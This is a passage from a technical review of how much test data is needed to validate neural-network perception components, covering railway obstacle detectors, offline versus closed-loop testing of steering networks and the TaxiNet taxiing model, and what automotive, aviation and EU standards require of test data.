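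E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) (1 − e^(−p₂x)) … (1 − e^(−pₘx))] dx.

The expression in square brackets is roughly the probability that at least one class is still missing after x draws. The average number of draws needed to see every class usually depends mainly on the rarest class. If one of ten classes has a probability of 0.001 and the other nine share the rest equally, the average is about 1,000 draws.

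The average number of draws isn't enough, because some runs need more. Testers therefore repeat the whole exercise many times and find a number of draws that completes the collection in nearly every run. They then add a hypothetical class of obstacles that the network overlooks and assume a probability for it. They calculate how many more runs they need to encounter this class at least once with high confidence, and carry them out. If no such obstacle turns up, they conclude that the list of classes is complete.

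The study defines the test images as adequate when they have covered every known class and would very probably have revealed an unknown class of the assumed size.

### Whether the classes save images

The last step is the one that matters for safety, and dividing obstacles into classes doesn't reduce the number of random draws it takes. Finding an unseen class of probability p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p draws, as many as a failure-free test needs to exclude a failure probability of p. A class that makes up one obstacle in 1,000 again requires 2,995 draws, however many other classes the testers have already collected.

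Covering the known classes can only increase the number of images needed. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes, testers need about 9,900 images for a 95% chance of seeing them all, more than three times as many as they need to look for the unseen class. The repeated runs multiply the work, since 100 runs of 1,000 images require 100,000 draws.

In the first version of the method, the two tests are the same. Every image that the network classifies as an obstacle belongs to some class, so an obstacle image that fits no class is an obstacle the network missed. A network with a miss probability of 0.04 would miss the obstacle in about three of 74 images. Gleirscher and colleagues tell testers to retrain the network if a "substantial number" of images fit no class, but don't say how many that is. A network that passed the search for an unseen class of probability 0.001 would miss fewer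 than one obstacle in 1,000, compared with 40 in 1,000 for the network in their risk calculation.

Peleska and colleagues fix this contradiction by also forming classes from the images that the network gets wrong. Their estimate of the miss probability is

(sum of the frequencies of all classes of missed obstacles) + (probability of a class not yet seen),

with a margin for chance. They count every image in an unseen class as a miss, which is cautious. But the first term is only the ordinary miss rate in a different form. If the network misses 120 of 3,000 obstacles and these fall into eight classes, the eight frequencies add up to 4%.

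Classes could still be useful as a warning. By Good and Turing's estimate, the share of images that are the only member of their class approximates the chance that the next image will belong to a new class. If 30 of 3,000 images are alone in their class, about 1% of future images will be of a kind the testers have never seen. An ordinary count of misses doesn't provide this information. However, Peleska and colleagues tried identifying classes only on a small network that reads handwritten digits, so nobody knows how many classes a real obstacle detector would have or whether they would mean anything.

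They also work out what plain sampling would cost. To estimate a miss rate of 0.04 to within 0.001 with 99.9% confidence, they need at least 367,702 images. The formula for the margin e is

e ≈ 1/(2n) + 3.09 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / n).

The risk calculation doesn't need this precision. Raising the miss rate from 0.04 to 0.05 raises the hazard rate from 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, which is still far below the limit. A margin of 0.01 is therefore enough, and the same formula then gives fewer than 3,800 images. But if the independence assumption is wrong, even 367,702 images for each recogniser would not make the result valid.

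Their main objection to plain sampling is that the network may not distinguish obstacles that look different to people, so the samples may not be independent. But if testers draw encounters at random, the results are independent no matter how the network processes them. The main difficulty is drawing at random, which the class-based method also requires.

### The database behind the draws

The coupon problem assumes that every type of coupon is in the urn. The testers draw images from their database, with replacement. If the database contains no pictures of a person lying across the rails, no number of runs will reveal whether the network overlooks such people. The conclusion that the list of classes is complete therefore applies to the database, and extends to the railway only if the database is a fair sample of what trains meet.

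Peleska and colleagues report that no public database of railway obstacles existed at the end of 2023. RailSem19, the dataset Sahu and Carlan used in their experiment on railway tracks, doesn't provide one. At two demands per train per day, 100 trains would take 15 days to record 3,000 demands, and many of those would be degraded images without an obstacle. Fifteen days of recording would also miss most of the year's weather.

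Wiesbrock makes a similar objection to a method that divides inputs according to a network's own classes. He points out that the method relies on complete and representative training and validation data and cannot detect bias or gaps in them. He also doubts that the classes can be applied to more complex recognition systems.

His own method samples in proportion to a description of the ODD, so it starts from the railway rather than the neural network. In his example of automatic train operation, engineers state how often each kind of track, signal and weather occurs and how these depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. For example, if a quarter of all journeys take place in winter, a tenth take place in snow, and it snows only in winter, the algorithm can calculate that it snows on 40% of winter journeys.

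This spares engineers from writing long tables of conditional probabilities, but it doesn't supply knowledge they lack. If fog occurs on 10% of journeys and 30% take place at night, foggy nights could account for anywhere from 0% to 10% of journeys. Without more information from the engineers, an algorithm will select one value in that range. Several cameras are most likely to fail together in rare combinations of this kind.

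### Failures in common

The figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ assumes that the failure of one module says nothing about whether the other two will fail. Suppose instead that a small share of each module's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once. The hazard rate is then approximately

(2/24) × (share × 0.0016 + 0.0016³).

| Share of module failures common to all three | Misses per hour |
|---|---|
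| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the modules share 1% of their failures, the rate is 13 times the limit. To stay below the limit, they can share no more than about one failure in 1,300. The cubed term then no longer matters, and improving the recognisers helps only if it also reduces the shared failures.

Recognisers can fail together even if they have no hardware, software or training images in common, because some obstacles are hard for all of them. Suppose one obstacle in 20 is dark and lies close to the ground. Each channel misses 60% of these obstacles and 1% of all others, so its average miss rate is still about 4%. Suppose also that for any given obstacle, the six channels err independently. The probability that all six miss a random obstacle is then about

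0.05 × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.0023,

and the hazard rate is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, nearly 2,000 times the limit. Six channels would do worse than Gleirscher and colleagues expect of one module with two.

They consider one shared cause, bad weather. They argue that cameras can recognise dense fog because successive images look identical and show no shapes, and heavy snow or a sandstorm because the images look like random noise. They expect at least one channel to detect such conditions and the train to stop. That is reasonable when a camera can see nothing. In light mist, however, a camera may still show the rails and the nearest trees clearly but not a person 600 metres away, and neither check would raise an alarm.

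A better answer is to mix sensor technologies, and Gleirscher and colleagues recommend adding radar or lidar, which don't depend on daylight. In the example with dark obstacles, replacing one of the three camera modules with a lidar module that misses 1% of obstacles of every kind lowers the hazard rate to 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This rate is 36 times lower than before but still 54 times the limit, because the four remaining camera channels add little protection against an obstacle that is hard for any camera to detect.

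Railway standards limit reliance on redundancy for much the same reason. The electronics standard EN 50129 accepts it as a defence against random hardware faults but not against design errors, which identical or similar units are likely to share. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose certifying the detector under a newer standard for autonomous systems, which allows the failure model to include errors from imperfect training but doesn't make those errors independent between units.

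### Comparing what the channels look at

Gleirscher and colleagues check whether the two channels within a module are independent. For each test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. Testers record these pixels for both channels across all the images, then use a chi-squared test to compare how often combinations occur with how often they would occur by chance. If the two sets of pixels are related, the network needs new training data or a different structure. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues treat the two channels' misses as independent and multiply their probabilities.

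This test can reject a perfect pair of recognisers. Suppose 1,000 images show a person, half of them on the left of the track and half on the right, and both channels always detect the person from the correct pixels. Both then use pixels on the left in 500 images and on the right in the other 500. If the channels were unrelated, each of the four combinations of left and right would occur about 250 times. The chi-squared value is 1,000, and anything above 3.84 counts as evidence of a relationship at the usual 5% level. The pair would therefore fail the test, although the channels agree only because both detect the person correctly.

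It can also accept a dangerous pair of channels. If one relies on a person's head and the other on the feet, their pixels might show little relation, yet both channels might fail when darkness hides the whole person. Finding no relationship also doesn't prove that there is none, especially with few images. Even a grid of 10 × 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, so testers would have to group them before counting, and the study doesn't explain how.

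The more serious omission is that Gleirscher and colleagues describe the test for the two channels of one module but not for the three modules. They require the modules to have different training and different recognition software, and treat that as independence, even though the cubed term and most of the safety margin come from the modules.

Counting misses directly would be simpler. If two channels each miss 400 of 10,000 obstacles, they would both miss about 16 of the same obstacles by chance. If 10% of each channel's misses had a common cause, they would both miss about 53, an obvious difference.

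A similar count would work for all six channels. If they are independent, at least four of them should miss the same obstacle in only about 1 in 28,000 encounters. In the example with dark obstacles, this would happen in about 1 in 37. A few months of recordings from a handful of trains could therefore reveal a strong common weakness, as long as people check the recordings for obstacles that all the recognisers missed.

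A small common weakness is much harder to find. If the three modules share 1% of their failures, testers would need about 187,000 obstacles for a 95% chance of seeing all three fail on the same obstacle at least once. To show that joint failures are rare enough to meet the limit, they would need about 2.5 million obstacles with no joint failures. One train meeting two obstacles a day would take about 3,400 years to encounter that many.

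### Measuring the whole system in operation

The alternative to multiplying probabilities is to run the complete system and wait for the hazard to occur. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works for cars under ISO 21448, using the example of an emergency-braking system that might brake without cause. Engineers choose an everyday risk for comparison, such as rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. They divide the distance that all cars in a country travel in a year by the number of these collisions, and may apply a safety factor. The result is an acceptance criterion, the counterpart of the railway's tolerable hazard rate.

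They then convert the criterion into a driving distance. If dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate r, the number of events in a distance d follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−rd). For 95% confidence, the car must drive about 3/r without an event. If people drove 600 billion kilometres and caused 200,000 rear-end collisions a year (invented figures), they would cause one every 3 million kilometres, and the car would have to drive 9 million kilometres without needless braking.

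For the freight train, the same formula gives 30 million hours without a missed obstacle, which is again about 3,400 years. A fleet of 1,000 trains running continuously could finish in three and a half years, but the trains would need drivers on board and someone to check for missed obstacles, and the recognisers could not change during that time.

This effort would give the operators a result that doesn't depend on independence between modules. A field test counts a failure whether it comes from mist, a shared gap in the training data or a cause missing from the fault tree. It also replaces the assumed two demands a day with the number the trains actually encounter.

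Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the amount of driving. For each approach, they asked whether engineers can quantify the saving, what could make the result invalid, which steps of the argument are missing, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. Several approaches are promising, but each has missing steps or other serious weaknesses, and none can fully replace road testing.

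## Lane keeping and aircraft taxiing tested on images and in motion

Road tests of a complete system take so long that most teams judge a component by its score on recorded images. That score is easiest to trust when the component's outputs don't affect what the camera records next, but a steering network's outputs do. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from further left, and the network has to respond to that view. An offline test uses fixed images, so it never includes the views that the network's own errors would produce. A closed-loop test includes them because the network steers a real or simulated vehicle.

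### Three steering networks on 90 roads

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared offline and online testing on three public networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. Each network calculates a steering angle from images taken by a camera at the front of a car. On 5,614 images from a real drive, their average errors were about 0.9°, 1.4° and 1.0°.

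The team then created 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Together they covered every pair of values of 32 attributes, such as road shape and weather. For the offline test, the simulator moved the car along the correct path and recorded images with the correct steering angles. A network failed if its average error was 2.5° or more. For the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

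| Network | Closed-loop failures in 90 scenarios | Of these, missed by the offline test | Closed-loop failure rate after an offline pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 (53%) | 75% |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 (79%) | 76% |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 (70%) | 80% |

Passing a scenario offline was a poor predictor of passing it in closed loop. Autumn failed the closed-loop test in 84% of all scenarios and in 75% of those it had passed offline. For the other two networks, these two failure rates differed by only about four percentage points.

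The reverse case, an offline failure followed by acceptable driving, occurred only twice, and both times the road was too short for the car to drift further. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that large offline errors always lead to unsafe driving. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the networks drove unsafely in at least 80% of the scenarios anyway.

The disagreement arises partly because the average error doesn't show the direction of the errors. Suppose two networks are both wrong by 1° in every image, so both have an average error of 1°. One alternates between steering too far left and too far right, so the car wobbles but stays in its lane. The other always steers too far left, and the car drifts out of its lane unless the network corrects the drift once the images show it. In one of the 90 scenarios, the error stayed below 1° in every image, yet in the closed-loop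 test the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

The choice of limits may also have contributed. Ul Haq and colleagues derived the 2.5° limit from a car that takes 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h to drift one metre. In that time the car covers 22.5 metres, and 22.5 × sin 2.5° is about one metre. This calculation treats the steering error as an error in the direction of travel. If the front wheels stay turned 2.5° too far, the car follows a curve and, with 2.7 metres between its axles, ends up about four metres to the side. The offline limit may therefore have been too lenient. The researchers report that halving it changes the counts but not the conclusion that offline tests are too optimistic.

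Each simulated drive took up to 20 or 30 minutes, so the team looked for conditions in which an offline test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, the best rule they found predicted agreement between the two tests only 71% of the time. That rule applied to one network, on straight roads with a particular ground surface beside them. The rules also differed between networks, so developers could not reuse them for a new design.

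The simulated images were realistic enough for two of the networks, Autumn and Komanda. When the team matched simulated drives to parts of the real one, each network's average error on the simulated images was within 2.5° of its error on the real images in about 96% of the pairs. For Chauffeur the figure was only 66%, and in the remaining pairs its error was always larger on the simulated images. The real drive took place in sunny weather, so this check did not cover the simulated rain and snow.

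Ul Haq and colleagues accept offline testing for a component that only warns the driver, because its errors do not move the car and so cannot accumulate.

### Images from beside the normal path

An earlier experiment found that offline error predicts driving performance poorly, and that the choice of test images matters. For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, a free driving simulator. They compared each network's squared steering error on recorded images with the share of trips it completed in a simulated town. The table gives the strength of the correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

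| Recorded images | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|
| Forward camera, normal driving | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, with disturbances added to the steering | 0.54 |
| Forward camera and two cameras turned 30° to the sides | 0.77 |

A good driver keeps the car near the middle of the lane and pointed along it, so a recording of good driving contains hardly any images from other positions or angles. A network can do well on such a recording without ever having to correct a mistake. The side cameras and the steering disturbances add images taken as if from a car that has drifted or is pointing the wrong way, where the correct response is to steer back.

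Two of the networks had similar offline errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a large mistake during a turn. The mistake was too brief to affect its average error much, but one such mistake is enough to cause a crash.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds off-path views to real recordings. The method reconstructs each scene in three dimensions and produces images from positions up to two metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds. The test scores the path that the driving software plans from the original image, then scores the software on the artificial images, giving more weight to those closest to where the planned path would have taken the car.

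With this second stage, the correlation with closed-loop scores rose from 0.83 to 0.89 across 83 driving programs. However, these programs received the true positions of other road users instead of camera images. The result supports testing from off-path positions but doesn't show that a camera-based network responds to the artificial images as it would to real ones.

*NAVSIM* (2024) found that offline scores agreed better with closed-loop results when the simulated drives lasted four seconds instead of 15. This fits the explanation that errors accumulate, since a car has little time to leave the recorded path in four seconds.

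### Offline scores that track driving more closely

Testers can change the score instead of the images. Codevilla and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.61 by using the absolute error instead of the squared error. It reached 0.65 when they counted only how often the network confused left, straight and right. Adding up errors over successive images did not help, although this score should detect steady drift.

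These improvements did not all carry over to harder driving. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 networks on longer routes in CARLA and included collisions and traffic violations in the driving score. The correlation for the left-straight-right score fell to 0.22. Their own score, which gives more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain, reached 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best existing score. They measure uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs.

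Some of the 82 networks were copies the team had deliberately weakened in the same way, by switching off 10% to 30% of their parts during the test. Networks that range from good to badly damaged are easier to rank than several good candidates, so the correlation may be lower in practice. The team also optimised the weights in its score. On long outdoor routes with a small remote-controlled car, the new score predicted the driving score less well than plain average error did.

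*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving systems that other researchers had tested both open-loop and closed-loop. For seven of them, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not predict closed-loop performance. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but its table gives −0.14. Neither is distinguishable from zero with seven systems. The distance is a poor measure partly because it penalises safe alternatives, such as passing a parked van sooner or later than the recorded driver did.

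The score from *NAVSIM* did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It moves the car along its planned path among recorded traffic for four seconds and checks for collisions, driving off the road, near-collisions, discomfort and lack of progress. The correlations for its parts were very uneven:

| Part of the score | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
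| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No collisions for which the car is at fault | 0.45 |

The closed-loop driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for violations, so it also rewards progress. This table therefore does not show that progress matters more than safety. The study does not report how well the offline collision score predicts closed-loop collisions, which a safety engineer would want to know.

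The system with the best offline collision score came only fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That doesn't fit their description of the scoring rules for these results, which count slow driving towards a separate measure.

Even a correlation of 0.90 only helps to rank systems, but a safety case has to support a claim about one particular system. Two of the eight systems had the same offline collision score, 98.5%, but one completed 31% of its closed-loop routes without a violation and the other completed 70%. Offline scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which offline error and closed-loop failures were closely related within one family of networks but not across different designs.

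*DriveE2E* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for difficult and varied driving. The network with the largest offline error also drove worst, but the better networks ranked differently by offline error than by driving performance. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends combining a score on real recordings with a closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts to the car.

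### Where on the road the errors fall

An overall error rate also leaves out where the vehicle is when the network makes its errors. Suppose a vehicle makes 100 steering decisions, 90 near the centre of the road and 10 at the edge, and leaves the road only if the network makes an error at the edge. An overall error rate of 1% means one error in 100 decisions on average. If the errors occur only near the centre, the vehicle never leaves the road. If they occur only at the edge, the error rate there is 10%, and the chance of leaving the road at least once is

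1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If the error rate is 1% everywhere, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The overall score is the same in all three cases.

Testers could measure the error rate separately at the centre and at the edge, but they would still need to know how often the vehicle is at the edge. That depends partly on the network, because its errors near the centre take the vehicle to the edge. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates how position and errors affect each other for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways.

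### TaxiNet and its confusion matrices

TaxiNet uses an image of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses the two estimates to steer. The safety requirements are that the aircraft stays within eight metres of the centre line and that its heading stays within 35° of the line's direction.

Păsăreanu and colleagues do not analyse the network's millions of calculations. They replace the camera and network with a table of error probabilities, measured on 11,108 labelled images. To keep the table small, they divide the distance from the centre line into five zones (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and the heading into three directions. For each true value, they count how often the network reports each possible value. Such a table is called a confusion matrix, and the one for heading looks like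 this:

| True heading | Images | Reported as left | Reported as straight | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network classifies heading with 70% accuracy overall, but it recognises a heading to the left far more reliably than one to the right. Its overall accuracy for position is 62%. Many of the position errors are harmless because the controller responds in the same way to "left" and "far left". A more dangerous error, classifying an aircraft at the far right as in the centre, occurs in 24% of images from that zone.

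The team combines the two tables with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually breaks one of the two requirements.

An aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, can leave the taxiway after three decisions:

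1. The network reports that the aircraft is pointing left, and the controller turns it to the right. The probability of a wrong right turn from this position, including other combinations of errors that cause one, is 0.27.
2. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. With probability 0.20, the network's estimates lead the controller to keep going straight, which takes the aircraft to the far right.
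3. With probability 0.17, the controller again keeps going straight, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

The probability of this sequence is 0.27 × 0.20 × 0.17, or about 0.9%. Over longer periods there are many more routes to the edge, but about 99% of the exits in the model are still on the right, where the network's errors are worst. Developers can use this result to decide which images to collect for training, which they could not do from either overall accuracy figure.

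### Runtime checks and the size of the dataset

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They derived its rules from a separate set of 5,554 images, using patterns of neuron values that occurred only with large errors. If an image matches a rule, the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row.

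The check rejected 18% of the 11,108 images. On the remaining images, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. The published code and error probabilities give these results for an aircraft that starts on the centre line:

| Outcome | Steering decisions | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Leaves the taxiway | 10 | 7.9% | 4.6% |
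| Turns too far | 3 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Turns too far | 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% |

No airport could accept these figures, but they come from a very coarse model that the study uses to demonstrate the method. In this model, one wrong turn moves the aircraft into the next zone. The comparison is still useful because raising accuracy by only four to six percentage points cuts the probability of leaving the taxiway within ten decisions by more than 40%.

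The benefit of the check depends on the assumption that each new image is an independent attempt. If so, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.18¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 30 million. But if the check rejects one image, it will probably reject another taken from almost the same place in the same light. The system would then abort far more often than the model predicts.

The size of the dataset affects the width of the confidence intervals used in the calculation. The network reported 151 of 629 aircraft at the far right as being in the centre, or 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 27%. With only 100 images from that zone, the interval would be about 16% to 32%. A second program, FACT, uses the counts from every row of the tables to calculate an interval for the probability of breaking a safety requirement.

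This part of the method is still slow. PRISM could analyse a model of 29 decisions in less than a tenth of a second, but FACT could not analyse more than three decisions within two hours. Even to reach three, the team left out every kind of error that had not occurred in the data. For example, the network classified none of the 398 aircraft at the far left as being on the right, but with so few images the true probability of that error could still be as high as 0.75%. Such an error could make the controller steer the aircraft off the taxiway. In the one case where the team could calculate the interval both ways, leaving out these errors made very little difference, but it might matter more for another system.

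Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) had proposed a similar calculation in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They also build a Markov chain from a confusion matrix and the controller. They then calculate the probability that the system satisfies a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "if a pedestrian is at the crossing, the car stops before reaching it". The probability depends on where the vehicle starts and what is really in front of it.

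They also calculate how this probability changes with the classifier's precision and recall. Engineers could reverse this calculation, starting with an acceptable probability of breaking the rule and finding the precision and recall the classifier needs. SMIRK's 7% limit on misses was not derived this way. Păsăreanu and colleagues add the runtime checks and the confidence intervals, which matter for a safety case because the entries in a confusion matrix are only estimates.

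### Errors that last longer than one image

Both methods treat the error probability in a given state as the same each time the vehicle is in that state. In reality, darkness or a wet surface can last for a whole journey. Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway after three errors in a row. The error rate is 1% in good light and 50% in the dark, and one journey in ten takes place in the dark. A single confusion matrix for all conditions has an error rate of 5.9%, which gives a probability of 0.059³, or about 0.02%, for three errors in a row. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of journey separately:

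0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 1.25%.

The combined matrix, like SMIRK's miss rate per image, hides this clustering, and it understates the danger by a factor of about 60.

TaxiNet's accuracy changes with the light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measures separate confusion matrices for bright and dark conditions, an approach that helps only with conditions that engineers have listed. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight in bright images, the network gave the correct answer 964 times and one particular wrong heading 44 times. In dark images of the same position, it gave the correct answer 499 times and that wrong heading 621 times.

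Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from a distribution that does not change over time. They leave relaxing this assumption and checking the model in hardware simulations to future work. Nobody will know how much the coarse zones and simple rules distort the calculated probabilities until someone compares them with an aircraft's actual movements. A closed-loop simulation with images avoids the coarse zones, but it still depends on a model of the vehicle and on artificial images.

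### Images for every position the vehicle can reach

A random sample of normal operation is the wrong test dataset for a component that steers, because it can contain very few images from the edge of the road. Showing that the error rate there is below 0.001 again requires testing the component on about 3,000 independent images from the edge without an error. If human drivers are at the edge in one image out of 1,000, a team would have to record three million independent images to collect those 3,000.

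The team can produce these images deliberately by mounting cameras at an angle, having a driver weave on a closed road, or generating images from other positions. But an angled camera imitates a car pointing the wrong way but not one in the wrong position, a closed road lacks ordinary traffic, and generated images raise the same doubts as the artificial snow on the stop signs.

As with the underwater vehicle, the share of test images from each position need not match that position's share in use. In the TaxiNet method, the team doesn't have to estimate the shares in use from recordings, because the model calculates how often the aircraft reaches each position, and recordings made with one network would give the wrong shares for the next network. Within each position, light, weather and surface still have to occur in realistic proportions, or the team has to measure them separately.

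The number of images needed from each position depends on how much that position affects the result. TaxiNet's dataset has 4,084 images from the centre zone and 629 from the far right, although nearly all the exits in the model are on the right. Another 1,000 images from the far right would narrow the confidence interval for the 24% error rate there by more than a third, while another 1,000 from the centre would narrow the intervals for that zone by only about a tenth.

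The team also needs complete, ordered image sequences to find out how long errors last. Even these cannot show how the vehicle would have moved if the network had been steering, so adequate tests of a steering component must include closed-loop runs. Those runs should start from off-centre positions as well as from the middle of the lane.

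## What standards and laws require of test data

The main standards and laws list properties that test data should have, such as completeness, but don't set a minimum number of test images or a permitted miss rate for a component such as a car's pedestrian detector. The manufacturer has to decide how much data is enough and justify the decision.

Standards are mostly voluntary, but ignoring them is risky. Product law typically requires manufacturers to follow the state of the art, which standards help to define (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025, *What's Really Different with AI?*).

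### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. If engineers discover that a detector misses people in dark coats in the rain, that becomes a known hazardous scenario. They can improve the software or restrict the operational design domain (ODD), then test again until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the Tempe collision, someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road was apparently an unknown hazardous scenario for Uber.

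Known and unknown scenarios require different test data. Engineers can deliberately collect pictures of people in dark coats in the rain, but to find scenarios nobody has thought of, they have to drive widely and count the unexpected ones they encounter. ISO 21448 requires evidence that the risk from both kinds is acceptably low. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criterion for the whole car, which ties the tests closely to safety on the road but doesn't give the detector's developers a specific target.

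ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the trained component. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. It treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle. Engineers analyse how flaws in the data could cause harm, write requirements, design the dataset, collect and label the data, verify and validate the result, and maintain it as conditions change. Verification checks whether the dataset meets its requirements, while validation checks whether it suits its purpose. A dataset with the required 500 rainy images could pass verification but fail validation if all 500 come from one street.

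The specification lists properties such as accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence, but sets no thresholds for them. According to Nolte and colleagues, it also assumes that engineers have already analysed the whole car and written its safety requirements. It requires them to trace the data back to those requirements but gives no specific method.

Nolte and colleagues show one way to derive a data requirement from a safety goal. In their hypothetical example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The car fails to predict what a hidden pedestrian will do because nobody specified that there could be hidden areas with people in them. In ISO 21448's terms, the triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in such an area. From this they derive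 the requirement that the training dataset contain labelled hidden areas.

Each step follows from the one before, but a dataset with a single labelled hidden area would satisfy the final requirement. SMIRK's requirement to include every type of pedestrian has the same weakness. A developer still needs to know how many hidden pedestrians to test and how many the car may fail to anticipate. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that turning goals for the whole car into pass-or-fail criteria is an unsolved problem that would exist even if the car contained no trained components.

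### Aviation

Aviation authorities set numerical limits on how often a failure may happen, with lower limits for failures that have worse effects. Engineers divide the permitted rate among the parts of the aircraft, but *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* notes that they have only ever done this for hardware. For software, they rely on a disciplined development process, which is stricter when the possible consequences are more severe.

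The paper extends the numerical approach to a neural network that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilots should see the sign anyway, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure and may happen once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree assigns part of this allowance to signs that the network misses. With an average of two signs per flight, the paper arrives at a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

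The network gets 12 images of each sign, and other software confirms the sign if the network finds it in enough of them. Suppose six are enough, so the system fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the misses are independent, the network can miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the safety objective. If whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, the network can miss it in only 0.02%. The two limits differ by a factor of about 600. Testing whole encounters avoids having to assume how the misses are related, but requires about 15,000 signs without a miss.

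The paper reports that current guidance doesn't clarify how to derive a requirement on the network from a safety objective. EASA's guidance comes close to defining adequate data, however. Under it, a dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the operational design domain (ODD), and representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to those of the data seen in operation. But coverage is sufficient if it meets the data requirements, which the applicant writes.

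EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, recommends that the amount of evidence depend on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. It suggests asking applicants, among other things, how they selected and labelled their data and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. An EASA-funded research project offers a grid for selecting methods to check completeness and representativeness. This should help developers who don't know where to start, but choosing a method doesn't establish what result is good enough.

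Binding rules will take some time yet. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. As of September, it had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal still has to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

The industry standard is late as well. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it as ARP6983 and ED-324. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

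The first edition will cover only components that are trained on labelled data and don't keep learning in use. It will also exclude functions that need either of the two strictest assurance levels, so it will not apply where a failure could be catastrophic. Within those limits, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a machine-learning component as safe if its performance meets set thresholds. This is reasonable if the thresholds come from the aircraft's safety assessment, as the committee intends, but the "No Entry" sign example shows how much one assumption about the images can change a threshold.

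### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires test data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". It also requires developers to consider the place and setting in which people will use the system. A pedestrian detector for use in Finland therefore needs test data that reflect Finnish winters.

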